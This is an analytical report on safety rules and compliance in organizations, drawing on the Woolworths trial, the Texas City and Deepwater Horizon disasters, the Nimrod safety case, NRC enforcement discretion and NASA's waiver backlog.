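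### The Woolworths trial

The trial took place at Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain, from September 2015 to October 2016. Oberg, a doctoral student whose supervisors included Dekker, led the research in 30 Queensland stores. Ten stores kept the company's safety system. Ten dropped every safety procedure that state or federal law did not require. The other ten dropped the same procedures, and their leaders attended three workshops on Safety Differently as part of a program to manage the change.

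Much of what the stores gave up was paperwork. Each month, head office sent out a "safety pack" of department checklists, topics for team talks and legally required tasks. Of the 20 stores that could drop the pack's compliance procedures, 19 did. Most of their managers said they now spent more time talking with staff about safety and less chasing signatures. Staff in these stores rated their managers higher on giving people authority and building their skills. One store decided that its box cutters were badly made and was allowed to try different ones.

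Oberg compared each group's lost-time injuries with the previous year's. She reported a statistically significant reduction in the stores that had held workshops (*p* = 0.03), with an effect size of 0.86 standard deviations, conventionally considered large. She reported no such reduction in the stores that had only removed the rules.

The trial therefore provides no good evidence that removing rules reduces injuries. No group held workshops while keeping the old rules, so the workshops alone may account for any reduction.

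Even the benefit of the combined program is uncertain. Oberg's graph of yearly lost-time injuries, apparently counted per store, has a scale that stops at three. If ten stores averaged two injuries each, the group would have 20, and chance alone would often move that total up or down by four or five. Oberg also compared the groups on several other measures, which raises the odds that at least one difference would look significant by luck.

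The groups may have differed from the start. Oberg calls the trial only "controlled", though it is sometimes described as randomized, and her lists suggest that each group's stores came largely from neighboring suburbs.

Oberg doubts that extra attention explains the result, because the researchers surveyed, emailed and observed all three groups. But only one group had workshops, which are also a form of attention. Staff who had just learned to feel responsible for safety might also have reported fewer of their injuries, although Oberg noticed no change in reporting. Woolworths funded her scholarship, and one of her supervisors had developed the approach she was testing.

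Oberg recommended that the company shorten the safety pack and hold workshops in more stores. The company kept demanding compliance. Woolworths Group's *Safety, Health and Wellbeing Policy* (2019) states that there will "never be an acceptable reason" not to comply with its safety procedures, although the company may have had fewer procedures by then.

### The critics

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who has studied disasters at refineries, gas plants and coal mines, argues in *Risk-management and rule-compliance* that assessing risks and following rules complement each other. Telling an operator to manage the risk gives him very little guidance about what to do at a particular valve, so organizations should turn the risk assessment into a rule for him where possible. Hopkins thinks people who make decisions about design and investment also need such rules.

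One of his cases is the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people. Operators who were restarting a distillation tower filled it above the level in the written procedure. They often did this because too low a level could damage the equipment that the tower fed. The gauge covered only the bottom of the tower and showed the level falling while the liquid was rising to the top, so the operators had no way of seeing how dangerous their habit had become.

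Dekker's supporters could fairly reply that managers who had studied ordinary start-ups would have found the habit and the reason for it. Simply enforcing the procedure would have left the operators worried about damaging the equipment.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *Safety III* (2020) that Safety-I, Hollnagel's description of how other people work on safety, bears almost no resemblance to what safety engineers do. Hospitals, for instance, sterilize their instruments without waiting for an outbreak. In her newer paper, she adds that "going right" is too vague to be a goal. A chemical plant can meet its production quota every day while increasing its releases of toxic chemicals.

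Leveson also warns that a long run without accidents makes people overconfident. She thinks safety specialists should work with staff and managers to anticipate hazards, rather than nurses and technicians being responsible for it. Her approach, Safety-III, is to design the whole system to stay safe when people vary what they do. For example, if a hospital's feeding tubes physically cannot connect to its oxygen lines, nobody has to remember a rule against connecting them.

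*Safe by design* (2020), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, describes the main reply to Leveson, which is that designs are always incomplete, so people will have to adapt whether or not the designer wants them to. The nuclear crews, for example, faced simulated emergencies that their procedures did not fully cover. Leveson partly agrees, since she wants designers to leave people room to deal with unexpected events. She even wrote a letter with Dekker, *The bad apple theory won't work* (2014), against blaming accidents on bad individuals.

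The critics also criticize one another. Leveson accuses Hollnagel of attacking a position that nobody holds. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, accuses her of doing the same to James Reason by treating his model of accidents as a row of falling dominoes. In Reason's model, the failure of one safeguard does not cause the next to fail.

Cooper (2020), a safety consultant, objects mainly to the lack of evidence. In *The Emperor has no clothes*, he found no peer-reviewed evidence that Safety-II, Safety Differently or similar approaches reduce injuries, and called for field experiments. The Woolworths results were published as a report for the company, so they would not have met his standard of peer-reviewed evidence. He also notes that Australian construction firms have counted positive safety activities since 1994, and that researchers have rarely found a reliable link between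 those counts and safety outcomes.

Cooper describes deep-sea fishing as Hollnagel's philosophy in action, because skippers make decisions alone and keep fishing as conditions worsen. Where the industry has formal safety structures, its rate of fatal incidents is half as high. But skippers who stay out in a storm usually stand to gain a catch, and neither Hollnagel nor Dekker proposes leaving people to handle that kind of pressure alone. The example is better evidence against leaving safety entirely to individuals than against training them to adapt.

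Some researchers on Dekker's side largely accept the complaint about evidence. Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) wrote in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* that the field was stagnating for lack of empirical progress, and urged researchers to describe work before prescribing changes to it. Andrew Rae, who supervised Oberg, has also questioned one of Hollnagel's main arguments. He said on the podcast *The Safety of Work* that if the world really were too complex to understand, any new approach would face the same problem as the old ones.

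### Two models of rules

*Working to rule or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviews research on workplace rules since 1986 and finds two ways of thinking about them, which resemble the two views Dekker described. *The fog of work* (Hartley, Dainty and colleagues) summarizes the strengths and weaknesses of each.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What a rule is | A fixed limit that experts write and managers impose | A routine that skilled workers develop on the job and keep adjusting |
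| What a violation is | Bad behavior to suppress | Often a skilled response to circumstances |
| Main strengths | Helps novices, and suits a few rules that nobody should ever break | Copes better with varied and ambiguous work |
| Main weaknesses | Handles exceptions badly and can encourage blame | Is hard to audit and hard for novices to learn |

Workplaces use both compliance and adaptation. Hartley and colleagues studied healthcare, construction and logistics, and found more top-down rules where conditions were controlled and more local practice where conditions kept changing. Delivery drivers combined their formal training in lifting with tricks they had learned from colleagues. They asked for help with a heavy object only if a colleague was nearby and free. Deciding this case by case may be good judgment, or it may lead to back injuries.

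Local routines can also stay hidden. *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* (Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues, 2022), which Dekker co-wrote, reports on interviews with 12 members of a Dutch air force squadron and describes 33 situations in which goals such as safety and productivity conflicted. For example, the squadron had condensed the slow paperwork for requesting training grounds into one page, which the rules allowed. Members passed such routines on informally, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had tested them for new risks.

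Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues argue that the air force's Model 1 approach kept the routines hidden, and they recommend adding Model 2. Their argument is plausible, but they chose the squadron because it seemed good at inventing such routines, and they judged the benefits from its members' own accounts.

### One rule through the cycle

Hale and Borys tried to combine the two models in a cycle for managing rules. Hale, Borys and Adams describe its nine steps in *Safety regulation*. An organization monitors how people use a rule, evaluates the violations and exceptions, and then enforces, redesigns or scraps the rule. If it needs a new rule, it analyzes the hazards again, writes the rule, tests it and trains people to use it. Workers take part throughout, especially in evaluation and redesign.

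For example, the Dutch coke factory requires workers to fetch extinguishers for even a very short weld, but one repairman wanted to use a nearby fire hose instead. Suppose the weld is near the gas-cleaning plant, where the factory also requires a carbon monoxide sample.

A supervisor notices that crews are welding without extinguishers. He asks why instead of reprimanding them at once, and brings in a fire specialist to check whether the hose protects them as well as they think. If it does not, perhaps because of electrical equipment nearby, the rule is a good one. The factory explains the reason for it, retrains the crews and enforces it. It might also put extinguishers beside the ovens so that nobody has to fetch them.

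If the hose works as well as the extinguishers, the factory reviews the hazards again. A hose can put out a fire but does nothing about gas, so the crews still need to take the gas sample. The crews and the specialist might write a new rule that allows a hose in place of extinguishers for short welds, as long as someone has checked the water pressure. They try it on a few jobs, correct any problems, get it approved and train the other crews. The supervisor then monitors how people use the new rule. He also needs a procedure for exceptions, such as a day when the hose is out of service.

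The factory could scrap the rule altogether if it no longer needed the welds, for instance because it had started using bolted parts.

A company cannot complete this cycle for an outside regulator's rule, because it cannot rewrite the rule. Hale and colleagues warn that if such a rule seems unworkable, workers and their supervisors will bend or break it together. They think regulators can reduce the problem by setting goals, or by requiring companies to assess their own risks, instead of prescribing exact actions. However, small firms often find flexible rules hard to apply and ask for simple instructions. Exact rules also help when people have little time to decide or need to predict what others will do. Drivers, for example, need to know which side of the road others will use.

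The British Institution of Occupational Safety and Health has turned the cycle into guidance for employers, according to HSM Search's *New guidance to help bosses better protect their workforces*. Hale and Borys had proposed the cycle for field testing, but nobody seems to have published a trial showing that it reduces violations or accidents.

### Hidden hazards and late feedback

The two sides often have different jobs in mind. A supermarket worker can see a wet floor, and a store that buys new box cutters will probably learn within a year or two whether fewer people cut themselves. The operators at Texas City could not see how full the tower was, and they could learn little about the risk of a rare disaster from earlier start-ups that had ended safely. The aircraft carriers Dekker discusses are dangerous, but their crews land aircraft repeatedly, and everyone on deck can see when a landing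 goes badly.

People sometimes take risks even when they recognize the hazard. Fishing skippers may stay out in a storm they know is dangerous. The British foreman who developed white finger knew about the limit on chainsaw use, but the damage built up too slowly to deter him.

An organization can sometimes make a hidden hazard visible. A gauge covering the full height of the tower would have warned the Texas City operators, and Leveson and Dekker could presumably both have supported installing one. Without such feedback, workers have to rely on what engineers know, which is usually passed on through rules. The case for demanding compliance is strongest in these situations, especially if workers can challenge a rule and get a quick answer, as maintenance crews could at the American nuclear plants.

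The same job may call for both approaches. An experienced welder at the coke factory can probably help judge whether a hose is as good as an extinguisher. But carbon monoxide has no color or smell, so he cannot tell by looking around whether it is safe to skip the sample.

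## What happens when a safety management system exists mainly on paper?

A safety management system is the set of policies, procedures, checks and audits that an organization uses to control its hazards. It exists mainly on paper if it satisfies auditors but does not govern what the organization does. BP's Texas City refinery largely had this problem in 2005. Staff signed for checks that nobody had finished, and auditors kept finding overdue safety work. Rewriting the rules would have fixed few of these failures. Some of the most important rules did not exist on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig five years later.

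### The startup at Texas City

The 15 people who died at Texas City on March 23, 2005, were contractors working in and around temporary trailers. Nearby, operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a vent stack and evaporated. The vapor caught fire, probably when it reached an idling pickup truck.

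The written procedure required operators to fill the tower to a gauge reading of 50 percent, or about 6.5 feet, and let an automatic valve send liquid to storage. Crews seldom did this. BP's computers recorded 19 startups since April 2000, including the last one. In 15 of them, the liquid rose above the top of the gauge's range, about nine feet up, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. Crews kept both the level within the gauge's range and the pressure within its limit in only one startup. Nobody had investigated the earlier startups. Engineers and supervisors said they had not known about the departures from procedure, although managers had access to the records.

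The level in the tower tended to swing sharply during a startup, so the operators overfilled it to protect the equipment it fed. The procedure did not explain how to handle these swings, or how to stop partway and let another shift resume, as the crews did that night. Managers still certified the procedure every year as complete and up to date. They also let operators mark steps "not applicable" without the hazard review that BP's policy required for such changes.

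Overfilling and a closed outlet valve both helped send liquid to the top of the tower. The operator at the controls kept the valve closed partly because he believed his instructions were to send no heavy liquid to storage. A colleague thought he had given him different instructions. The night shift had left a one-line logbook entry and no record of which steps it had completed.

### Signatures without checks

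The level gauge was set for the wrong liquid density and showed about eight feet when the liquid stood at 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm had jammed, and dirt inside a sight glass kept operators from seeing the level directly. A pressure valve and an alarm on the drum below the vent stack did not work either. Staff had reported three of these five faults before the startup, including the gauge. Supervisors decided there was too little time to repair the gauge and planned to do it after the startup.

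The signed startup form did not match what had happened. A supervisor stopped technicians after they had tested only some of the alarms, because the startup was already under way, and then initialed the step as complete. A supervisor who had heard about the broken pressure valve signed that all the control valves worked. A trainee, following his supervisor's instructions, initialed the steps confirming that the unit had enough staff and that any unsafe conditions had been corrected.

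BP also had a formal safety review for startups after maintenance. A technical team was supposed to check the equipment, and senior managers had to confirm that all nonessential people had left the area. The refinery had been using this review for two years, but nobody carried it out for this startup because the area's coordinator did not know it applied.

Refinery policy also called for a risk analysis of any trailer within 350 feet of a process unit. The team responsible for one trailer had not been trained to do the analysis, so it attached a drawing of the trailer's interior layout instead. Nine more trailers arrived without any review. The nearest trailer stood 121 feet from the drum.

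### What BP already knew

In 2001, auditors from other BP sites found that some of Texas City's operating procedures were out of date and did not match what crews did. They recommended checking the procedures in every unit. A 2004 audit found that staff were still making changes before anyone had approved them, and that a fifth of open safety tasks were overdue.

The refinery's leaders told their own staff about the danger. In November 2004, they showed supervisors a slide titled "Texas City is not a safe place to work". A business plan dated eight days before the explosion included a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

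The refinery had been underfunded for years. Its capital spending fell 84 percent between 1992 and 2000, and maintenance spending fell 41 percent during the 1990s. After merging with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, BP told its refineries to cut costs by 25 percent. The central training staff shrank from 28 people to eight. BP's analysts concluded in 2002 that reduced maintenance had caused the refinery's poor condition. Maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, though much of the increase paid for breakdowns. The refinery had just made a record profit of more than $1 billion when BP's refining executives asked for another 25 percent cut in late 2004. The refinery's manager got less than half of the cut reversed.

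In July 2004, Texas City's leaders had also explained to a senior executive how they planned to comply with costly regulations. To save capital, they would rely where possible on "more people-dependent and operational controls," in effect rules, instead of new equipment. They acknowledged that this would leave less room for human error. At about the same time, the refinery's manager was stepping up punishment for workers who broke the rules.

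Executives were reassured by the refinery's personal injury rate, which was improving and counted toward bonuses. Most injuries come from common accidents such as falls, so the rate is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. One BP safety executive said the company's leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because injury rates had improved.

After the explosion, BP commissioned an outside panel to review its five US refineries. Former Secretary of State James Baker chaired it, and Nancy Leveson was a member. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found overdue safety work at all five. At the Cherry Point refinery in Washington State, auditors found in 2005 that nobody had tested the fire-water systems in two units. A 2002 audit had reported the same problem, and the refinery had closed that finding with what the later auditors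 called "intent of compliance". BP's audits mostly checked that legally required management systems were in place, and did much less to check whether they worked.

The four other refineries did not explode, so backlogs like these do not make a disaster inevitable. BP also could not have used them to work out which refinery was closest to a disaster.

Accounts differ on how much the budget cuts were to blame. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting and pressure to produce had impaired safety. CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reported that Baker's panel found no evidence that BP had intentionally scrimped on safety. The panel's own wording was more cautious, since it had too little information to conclude whether BP ever deliberately withheld money and had been instructed not to assign blame. The board's and the panel's findings are compatible,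 because a company can leave a refinery short of money without intending to make it dangerous.

### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas surged up from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 people. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned and operated the rig, and Halliburton provided the cement meant to seal the bottom of the well. The cement failed while the crew was preparing to leave the well for another rig to finish later, a step called temporary abandonment.

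The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that BP kept changing its plans until the last minute and often sent instructions to the rig with too little detail. BP had a formal review for changes to a well's design, but the commission's main report found that it did not usually apply such a review to changes in drilling procedures during the final days and weeks. BP's engineers on shore made these changes without a formal risk analysis. Their final plan had the crew remove much of the heavy drilling mud, whose weight held back the oil and gas, before installing another barrier to back up the cement.

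The crew first had to test the cement by lowering the pressure in the well and watching for a leak. Pressure kept rebuilding in the drill pipe, which meant that oil or gas was getting in. Experienced members of Transocean's crew suggested a harmless but implausible cause. BP's well site leaders, who represented the company on the rig, accepted this explanation and treated the test as a success. The National Academies concluded that the decision to go ahead despite several such warnings set off the disaster.

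The well site leaders had little written guidance on the test. No regulation explained how to conduct it or what result counted as a pass, according to ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation*. BP and Transocean had no standard procedure for it either. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016) reports that Transocean had policies for developing procedures but lacked written procedures and work instructions at the well.

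A "bridging document" was supposed to connect the two companies' safety systems. The board's investigators reported in 2012 that it covered only six personal safety topics, such as when to wear fall protection. It did not address the danger of losing control of the well. Transocean had recently had a similar near miss elsewhere but had not told the Deepwater Horizon's crew what it learned.

The last defense was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that can seal a well in an emergency. It had two control units in case one failed. Both had wiring faults and failed batteries, but in one the two faults happened to cancel each other out, according to ISHN. That unit probably worked on the night of the explosion, although the preventer still did not seal the well. A second unit gives much less protection if nobody checks that both work.

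The commission noted that many of the companies' risky decisions, "whether purposeful or not", saved time and money. This makes it harder to say that people at Macondo knowingly failed to put written rules into practice. BP and Transocean had elaborate written systems, but parts of those systems did not affect the decisions that made the well dangerous.

US regulators responded by requiring offshore companies to have safety management systems. A later government audit found that some companies still put more effort into documenting compliance than into managing risk, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB*.

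### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe, can also become a formality. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Britain's Ministry of Defence had recently paid the manufacturer, BAE Systems, to prepare a safety case for the aircraft.

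The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. BAE left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, without making this clear to the ministry. The ministry's independent adviser supported the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave recommended making safety cases shorter and clearer, and renaming them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for dangers instead of trying to prove there were none.

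### Decoupling

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave a more general explanation for the gap between an organization's documents and its work. They argued that organizations often adopt formal structures because governments, professions or the public expect them to. If a structure does not suit the work, the organization can keep it for outsiders to see while its staff work in another way, a practice Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They thought such organizations would avoid inspecting their own work closely, because an inspection would expose the gap. A school, for example, may check its teachers' qualifications carefully but seldom check what happens in their classrooms.

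The Swedish organization theorist Nils Brunsson took the idea further in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989). An organization facing conflicting demands can satisfy some people with what it says and others with what it does. A promise may even make action less likely, because it satisfies the people who were asking for action. Researchers have since applied the idea of decoupling to AI companies' safety frameworks.

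The signatures at Texas City are a good example of decoupling. The refinery could show an inspector a currently certified procedure and a form on which staff had initialed unfinished checks, while the crew started the tower in its usual way.

It fits BP's management less well. BP inspected itself often, and its auditors and consultants were blunt, but it failed to act on their findings. Its executives seem to have been misled by their own figures. Baker's panel described a large gap between how well BP's safety systems worked and how well the company thought they worked. Executives who know that a document is only for show will learn nothing new from another audit, though an audit might change their minds if they believe the document. BP's executives had both alarming audits and a reassuring injury rate, and they gave more weight to the injury rate.

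### Which failures would revision have fixed?

The table sorts the main failures by whether people could not follow the rule, the company did not pay for it, or nobody checked it. Some fit under more than one heading.

| What the rule or plan required | Main problem | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the Texas City tower only to 50 percent | Hard to follow as written | A new procedure, a hazard review and a better gauge |
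| Have working instruments before startup | Unfunded | Time and money for repairs |
| Replace the old vent stack with a flare | Unfunded | Money, or pressure from a regulator |
| Hold a safety review before startup | Unchecked | Enforcement |
| Analyze the risk to trailers | Unchecked | Training and enforcement |
| Keep both of the blowout preventer's control units working | Unchecked | Inspection |
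| Resolve the hazards in the Nimrod safety case | Unchecked | A reviewer who read the reports |

Only the rule about the tower's level comes close to being unworkable, and even that is uncertain, because four of the 19 startups stayed within the gauge's range. A procedure revised to match what crews did would have had them fill the tower past the point where they could see the level, making a dangerous practice official, as with the railway shunters. A proper revision would have started with a hazard review, which might well have shown that the tower needed a taller gauge or an automatic shutoff.

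There is still a good argument for revising the procedure. Operators who find part of a procedure out of date may stop relying on the rest, including the steps that protect them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought this had happened at Texas City. EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reported that BP's own investigators emphasized that staff had failed to follow procedures. Both accounts can be true, because the procedure's instruction to send liquid to storage was sound and following it would probably have prevented the overflow. But the operator who closed the valve thought he had orders to do so, and a more accurate procedure might not have changed his mind.

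Revising the rules would not have repaired the instruments. The supervisors who skipped the gauge had a startup to complete and may have felt they had no choice. BP could have delayed the startup, just as the owners of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* could afford to make the rule workable for their crew.

Cost was also a reason the refinery still used a vent stack, which released vapor straight into the air, instead of a flare, which would have burned the vapor safely. OSHA had cited a similar stack at the refinery as unsafe in 1992 but withdrew the citation in a settlement. In 2002, BP's engineers proposed connecting this stack to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option.

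Enforcing the rules that nobody checked would probably have helped, provided enforcement reached managers. The refinery had already used the safety review before other startups, so the review was workable. The refinery's record on another requirement suggests that incentives mattered too. In 2003, BP stopped counting completed process safety tasks toward bonuses. The share of tasks completed fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, and the refinery's process safety manager linked the decline to the change in bonuses.

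OSHA had inspected the refinery mostly after deaths and had few inspectors trained to examine such plants. After the explosion, it found 301 willful violations and fined BP $21 million, the largest fine OSHA had issued up to then. The fine was about 2 percent of the refinery's 2004 profit, so the threat of a similar fine probably would not have persuaded BP to spend much more on maintenance.

Two of the most important failures at Macondo do not appear in the table because they broke no rule. Nobody had written down what counted as passing the pressure test, and BP's review of design changes did not cover late changes in procedure. Revising the rules here would have meant adding requirements. A written standard might have stopped BP's well site leaders from explaining away the pressure in the drill pipe, or at least made them call someone on shore for permission to continue.

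## Can formal waivers replace silent noncompliance?

A waiver is recorded permission that a named authority gives in advance to depart from a rule in a stated case. It is useful when a rule is worth keeping but makes no sense in a particular situation. Airlines regularly fly with broken equipment under such permissions, and American nuclear plants occasionally obtain them to avoid a needless shutdown. But waivers can accumulate until they no longer protect anyone. NASA had granted more than 3,000 of them for critical parts of the space shuttle by the time it lost *Columbia* in 2003.

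### What a waiver process needs

The two mechanics at the Dutch coke factory who ground their last bolts without fire equipment could, in principle, have asked for a waiver before they started, explaining why the job was safe enough without extinguishers. Someone who was not responsible for getting the oven back into service would have decided, and might have required a compensating measure, such as a colleague standing by with a hose. The waiver would have covered only those bolts, and the factory would have kept a record for an inspector to check.

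If the mechanics had asked for approval afterwards, the approver would have been under pressure to excuse what they had already done. An approver who has to keep to the schedule has a reason to accept a weak justification. Without an expiry date, a temporary exception can last for years because nobody has to decide to continue it.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, makes similar recommendations in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017). Agencies should set standards for waivers, announce how long each one lasts and, where practicable, publish their reasons. They should also consider granting a waiver to a firm that can achieve the rule's purpose in another way.

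### Minimum equipment lists

An airline would have to cancel many flights if it grounded an aircraft for every broken part. A minimum equipment list sets out which items an aircraft can fly without, and under what conditions. Regulators approve a master list for each type of aircraft, and airlines base their own lists on it.

Anyone who finds a defect must enter it in the aircraft's maintenance record, according to NATA's *Aircraft Maintenance & System Technology Committee Best Practices* (2024), a guide from a US trade association. A certified mechanic then repairs the item or defers the repair under the list. To defer the repair, the mechanic deactivates the item and attaches a placard so that crews know not to use it. The list may also require extra maintenance or a change in how the crew flies.

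A sample entry from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, covers an item that the aircraft has one of but doesn't need. The airline still has to repair it within the category C interval, which is ten days, not counting the day of discovery, according to the aviation software company Aviatize. The limit is three days for category B and 120 days for category D.

The mechanics and pilots who use the list work for an airline that wants the aircraft to leave on time, but they cannot add an item to the list on the day. The regulator has already decided what the aircraft can do without, and did so when no flight was waiting to leave.

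NATA warns that an operator using the list still has to determine whether the aircraft is safe to fly with the items that are out of service. Two defects that are harmless separately may be dangerous together.

### A request to the nuclear regulator

A nuclear plant's license gives it a limited time to repair important safety equipment. If the repair takes longer, the plant may have to shut down, which carries risks of its own. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can therefore issue a notice of enforcement discretion, in which it agrees not to enforce a license requirement for a short time. The plant still violates its license, but the regulator knows about it and has set conditions.

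The request below is invented but follows the steps in the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), part of the agency's enforcement manual.

One of a plant's two emergency cooling pumps fails at 6 a.m. on Monday. The license allows 72 hours for the repair. On Tuesday, mechanics find a cracked shaft, and the replacement will not arrive until Thursday. The plant expects to install and test it by 6 a.m. on Saturday, 48 hours after the deadline.

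The plant contacts the NRC on Tuesday and sends a draft request. It has to explain why it could not reasonably have avoided the problem and why there is no time for the NRC's preferred option, an emergency change to the plant's license. It also has to show that it understands why the shaft cracked, since the other pump might have the same flaw. To compensate for the missing pump, the plant promises to postpone any work that could disable the other one.

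The plant then estimates the added risk. The NRC's numerical guideline for the whole period is an added probability of core damage of no more than 5 in 10 million. Suppose the plant's risk of core damage is 1 in 100,000 per year with both pumps working and 6 in 100,000 with one, assuming no other equipment is out for maintenance. Two days with one pump would add

(6 × 10⁻⁵ − 1 × 10⁻⁵) × 2/365 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁷,

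or about half of what the guideline allows. Five days would add 6.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is too much. The longest period within the guideline would be a little over three and a half days. The NRC calls this standard "no net increase" in risk, although the calculation allows a small one. There is a stricter guideline for a large release of radioactive material, and the plant can also make its case without numbers if it can defend the reasoning.

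NRC officials question the plant's staff, usually on a recorded line. An inspector stationed at the plant checks the staff's statements as far as possible, and the agency's analysts make their own risk estimate. The head of the NRC's regional office decides, but normally needs headquarters to agree. None of these officials has to meet the plant's production schedule.

If the NRC has not approved the request by 6 a.m. on Thursday, the plant must start doing what its license requires. If the NRC does approve it, the plant has two working days to submit the request in writing, and an inspector follows up. The permission ends on Saturday even if the pump is still broken. The NRC can end it sooner and can still penalize the plant for any mistakes that caused the pump to fail.

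Plants cannot use these notices for planned maintenance, for violations that have already occurred, or to exceed a safety limit in the license. They also need a special justification for a longer notice. (The manual gives the threshold as 72 hours in one place and five days in others.)

The NRC does refuse some exceptions. It denied Duke Energy two more years to meet a fire-protection standard because the added risk was about four times the most it would accept even at a very low-risk plant, according to EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation*. That presentation is critical of the NRC but describes the agency's analysis for enforcement notices as formal and highly structured. It also cites a 1997 GAO complaint that the NRC was not getting plants to fix known safety problems promptly. A strict process for short exceptions does not help with problems that never go through it.

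### Management of change

Refineries and chemical plants use a process called management of change for both temporary exceptions and permanent revisions. US rules require it for changes to hazardous processes, except when a company replaces a part with an equivalent one. *Management of Change* (1996), a section of a US Department of Energy handbook, reprints the requirements. Before making a change, the company has to address its technical basis, its effect on safety, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorize it.

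OSHA's standard also requires companies to record safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure, and to evaluate the consequences of going outside them. A reviewer can then check a proposed change against this information.

A company can still bypass the management-of-change process, as BP's managers did at Texas City when they let operators skip steps without a review. The rule also lets the company choose who approves a change, and that person may be a manager who wants production to resume. The process can therefore lack an independent approver even if it has every other element of a good waiver process.

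### How NASA came to accept foam strikes

*Columbia* broke apart on February 1, 2003, while returning to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. NASA's design requirements prohibited the tank from shedding such debris, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Yet debris had damaged *Columbia* on its first flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. Foam came off on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had pictures.

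If NASA managers declared an "in-flight anomaly", someone had to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. In 1983, a large piece of foam came off the external tank's left bipod ramp, near one of the points where the tank joined the shuttle. NASA closed the anomaly after repairing the shuttle's tiles, and the flight-review documents didn't mention correcting the foam loss.

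Another large piece of foam came off the ramp in 1992. One NASA office classified the damage as an "accepted risk", while another decided that the foam loss was not a safety issue. NASA's definition required an accepted risk to be fully understood and unlikely to recur, and foam loss met neither condition.

In October 2002, foam from the same ramp hit one of the shuttle's boosters. Managers had declared an anomaly after every earlier loss they knew of from this ramp, but this time they chose not to. They told the tank's engineers to report on the cause by December 5, although the next launch was due on November 10. They later moved the deadline until after *Columbia*'s planned return. A launch delay would have threatened the schedule for building the International Space Station.

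At the review before the November launch, managers heard that the tank was safe, partly because of an incorrect claim that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that the ramp would not shed foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that the ramp had shed foam on seven of the 72 flights with adequate pictures, or about 10 percent. Two of those losses had gone unnoticed until after the accident and another was *Columbia*'s own, but the safety office had also left out three that NASA knew about. At 10 percent per flight, the chance of at least one loss in the next two flights was 19 percent, compared with 2 percent on the safety office's estimate.

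In these decisions, which were not strictly waivers, managers relabeled the problem and could then keep flying without fixing it or proving it harmless.

### NASA's waiver backlog

NASA formally waived safety requirements but left many of the waivers unreviewed for years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 4,222 entries on NASA's critical items list for failures that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or 77 percent. More than 36 percent of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

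NASA granted waivers for parts it could not redesign or replace, and some parts, such as a wing, cannot have a backup, so a waiver did not necessarily mean that someone had been careless. But when three-quarters of critical items have a waiver, it no longer marks an item as unusually dangerous. ACUS advises agencies to consider revising a rule once they have approved many similar waivers. NASA could have written separate requirements for parts that cannot have a backup and kept waivers for unusual cases.

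In 1988, a committee warned that NASA had few consistent criteria for granting waivers and that the justifications seemed biased toward showing that the design was safe. In 2003, the shuttle program still controlled the schedule, the budget, the technical requirements and the waivers from those requirements. It also provided most of the funding for the safety staff who were supposed to check its work. The waivers were recorded in a section of a database that only experts could use effectively.

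The board contrasted NASA with SUBSAFE, the US Navy's program to keep submarines from flooding. SUBSAFE had achievable requirements and granted few waivers, and its program managers needed approval from separate technical and compliance organizations to change a requirement. The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. Launches under this system failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. However, the board chose these organizations for their good records, and military and commercial rockets may differ in other ways, so independent checks may explain only part of the difference.

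### The reforms after *Columbia*

The board recommended that only an independent technical authority be able to waive the shuttle's technical requirements. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer. Shortly before *Discovery*'s 2005 launch, the first after the accident, shuttle manager Wayne Hale was unsure whether the authority would finish examining every waiver in time, according to *Independent Safety Group Tackles Launch Waivers for Discovery's Flight*.

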